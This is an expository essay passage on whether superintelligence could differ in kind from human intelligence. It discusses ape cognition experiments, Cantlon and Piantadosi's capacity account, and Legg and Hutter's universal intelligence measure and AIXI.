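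Even if McGinn is right about people, it doesn't follow that software could do better, and both would have to be true for this to be a difference between humans and software. An AI system that learned its concepts from human writing might have the same gaps as the writers. A system that formed concepts very differently might not, but nobody can say what explanation it would find, and if it produced one, we might not be able to tell whether it was right.

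### Apes and people

The idea of quality superintelligence rests mainly on the comparison with chimpanzees, so it matters whether apes and people differ in kind. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He gave many examples of animals that seemed to reason, remember, imitate and feel curiosity.

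Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that many animals notice relations between things they perceive, but argued that only humans think about relations apart from the things related. In one test, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose between another identical pair and a pair of different shapes. None of the new shapes appeared in the first pair, so the animal has to match the pairs by the relation between their shapes. Baboons and pigeons could do this when the pairs were replaced with pictures of sixteen shapes, but did much worse when the pictures contained only a few.

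Penn and colleagues thought the animals were responding to how varied each picture looked. In information theory, the variety of *n* equally common shapes is log₂ *n* bits, so sixteen different shapes have 4 bits of variety and sixteen identical ones have none. With two shapes, the difference is only 1 bit. The animals found two shapes much harder than sixteen, as expected if they relied on variety. If they had understood the idea of sameness, they should have found two shapes as easy as sixteen, as people more or less do.

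Later experiments made this line less sharp. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons eventually learned to match pairs of shapes, after many thousands of attempts. Monkeys have also learned to put brackets in nested order, as in ( [ ] ), including brackets they hadn't practised on, although they needed more training than people. In *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi use such evidence to argue that language, mathematics and other uniquely human abilities came from a general increase in mental capacity rather than a new kind of mental machinery. On their account, human brains, which are about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, can take in, remember and process more information.

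Deutsch would reject this as well. Patel told him about a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, and suggested that the cat had formed a theory and tested it. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for moving around in unfamiliar places, and that another cat in the same position would do the same. He said no animal can tell a story, and that telling one takes the same creativity as forming an explanation. But a gradual increase in capacity might also produce storytelling at some point, so the absence of animal stories is consistent with both his view and Cantlon and Piantadosi's.

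Even if Darwin was right that human and animal minds differ only in degree, the chimpanzee comparison could still hold. To check whether brackets nest correctly, a reader has to remember each opening bracket until she reaches the one that closes it. Suppose two creatures follow this same procedure, but one can remember three brackets and the other thirty. Only the second can check brackets nested ten deep, however long the first is given, so a difference in the quantity of memory becomes a difference in kind in what they can achieve. Cantlon and Piantadosi can therefore be right about how human minds evolved even if chimpanzees would never discover quantum theory.

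If the first creature could use pencil and paper, it could check brackets nested to any depth. People keep notes and chimpanzees don't, which is the best reason to doubt that a larger mind would understand things we can't, as we understand things chimpanzees can't. Writing has removed the limit on how much people can store. Whether it has also removed every limit on what they can understand depends on whether they can always work through an idea piece by piece, as with the brackets, or must sometimes hold all of it in mind at once.

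### Measuring intelligence on one scale

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that puts apes, people and superintelligences on a single scale. Their score for an agent *π* is an average of how well it does at every task that a computer could set:

*Υ*(*π*) = sum over all tasks *μ* of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where *V* is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in the task, and the *K* in the exponent is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple tasks count for more.

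The weights also answer an objection that both LeCun's side and Hassabis mention, the "no free lunch" theorem. It implies that no method of prediction is better than any other if all possible worlds count equally. There are eight strings of three binary digits. Someone who sees the first two digits and guesses that the third will repeat the second is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. Someone who always guesses the opposite is right for the other four. But 000 and 111 are simpler than most strings, so the first person does better if simple worlds count for more. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition on the grounds that no finite system could be strong at such a wide range of tasks. But an agent can score respectably by doing well at the simpler ones.

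Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to justify treating intelligence as a continuum, without drawing an exact line between human-level AI and superintelligence. The human level has no special place on such a scale, which gives no reason to expect machines to stop there. The researchers don't apply the formula literally, which would be impossible because no program can work out the length of the shortest program for every task. They also expect real systems to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

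A single number hides this unevenness. Suppose that there were only three tasks:

| Task | Weight | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit long | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 bits long | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 bits long | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two agents have equal scores, but the first gets nothing from the third task. The score doesn't show whether it could never do the task, however long it tried, or has just never practised. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects more broadly to ranking AI on a single scale from less to more intelligent. A system may make mistakes that no person would and still have outstanding general intelligence, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it can do much else.

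Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out how long the agent takes to think and what goes on inside it. A superintelligence and a clerk working through its program with a pencil would get the same score if they gave the same answers at each turn. The formula is therefore a good measure of results, but it can't show whether anyone involved understands them.

AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined mathematically, has the highest possible score on the scale, although other agents may do better at particular tasks. It treats every computable world as a possible description of its own, gives simpler worlds more weight, revises the weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. But no program can complete the calculations this requires, so a superintelligence could only approximate AIXI, and the same is true of a person with paper.

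A continuous scale doesn't rule out differences in kind below the top, either. Speed is continuous, but a stone thrown upwards either reaches escape velocity or falls back to Earth.
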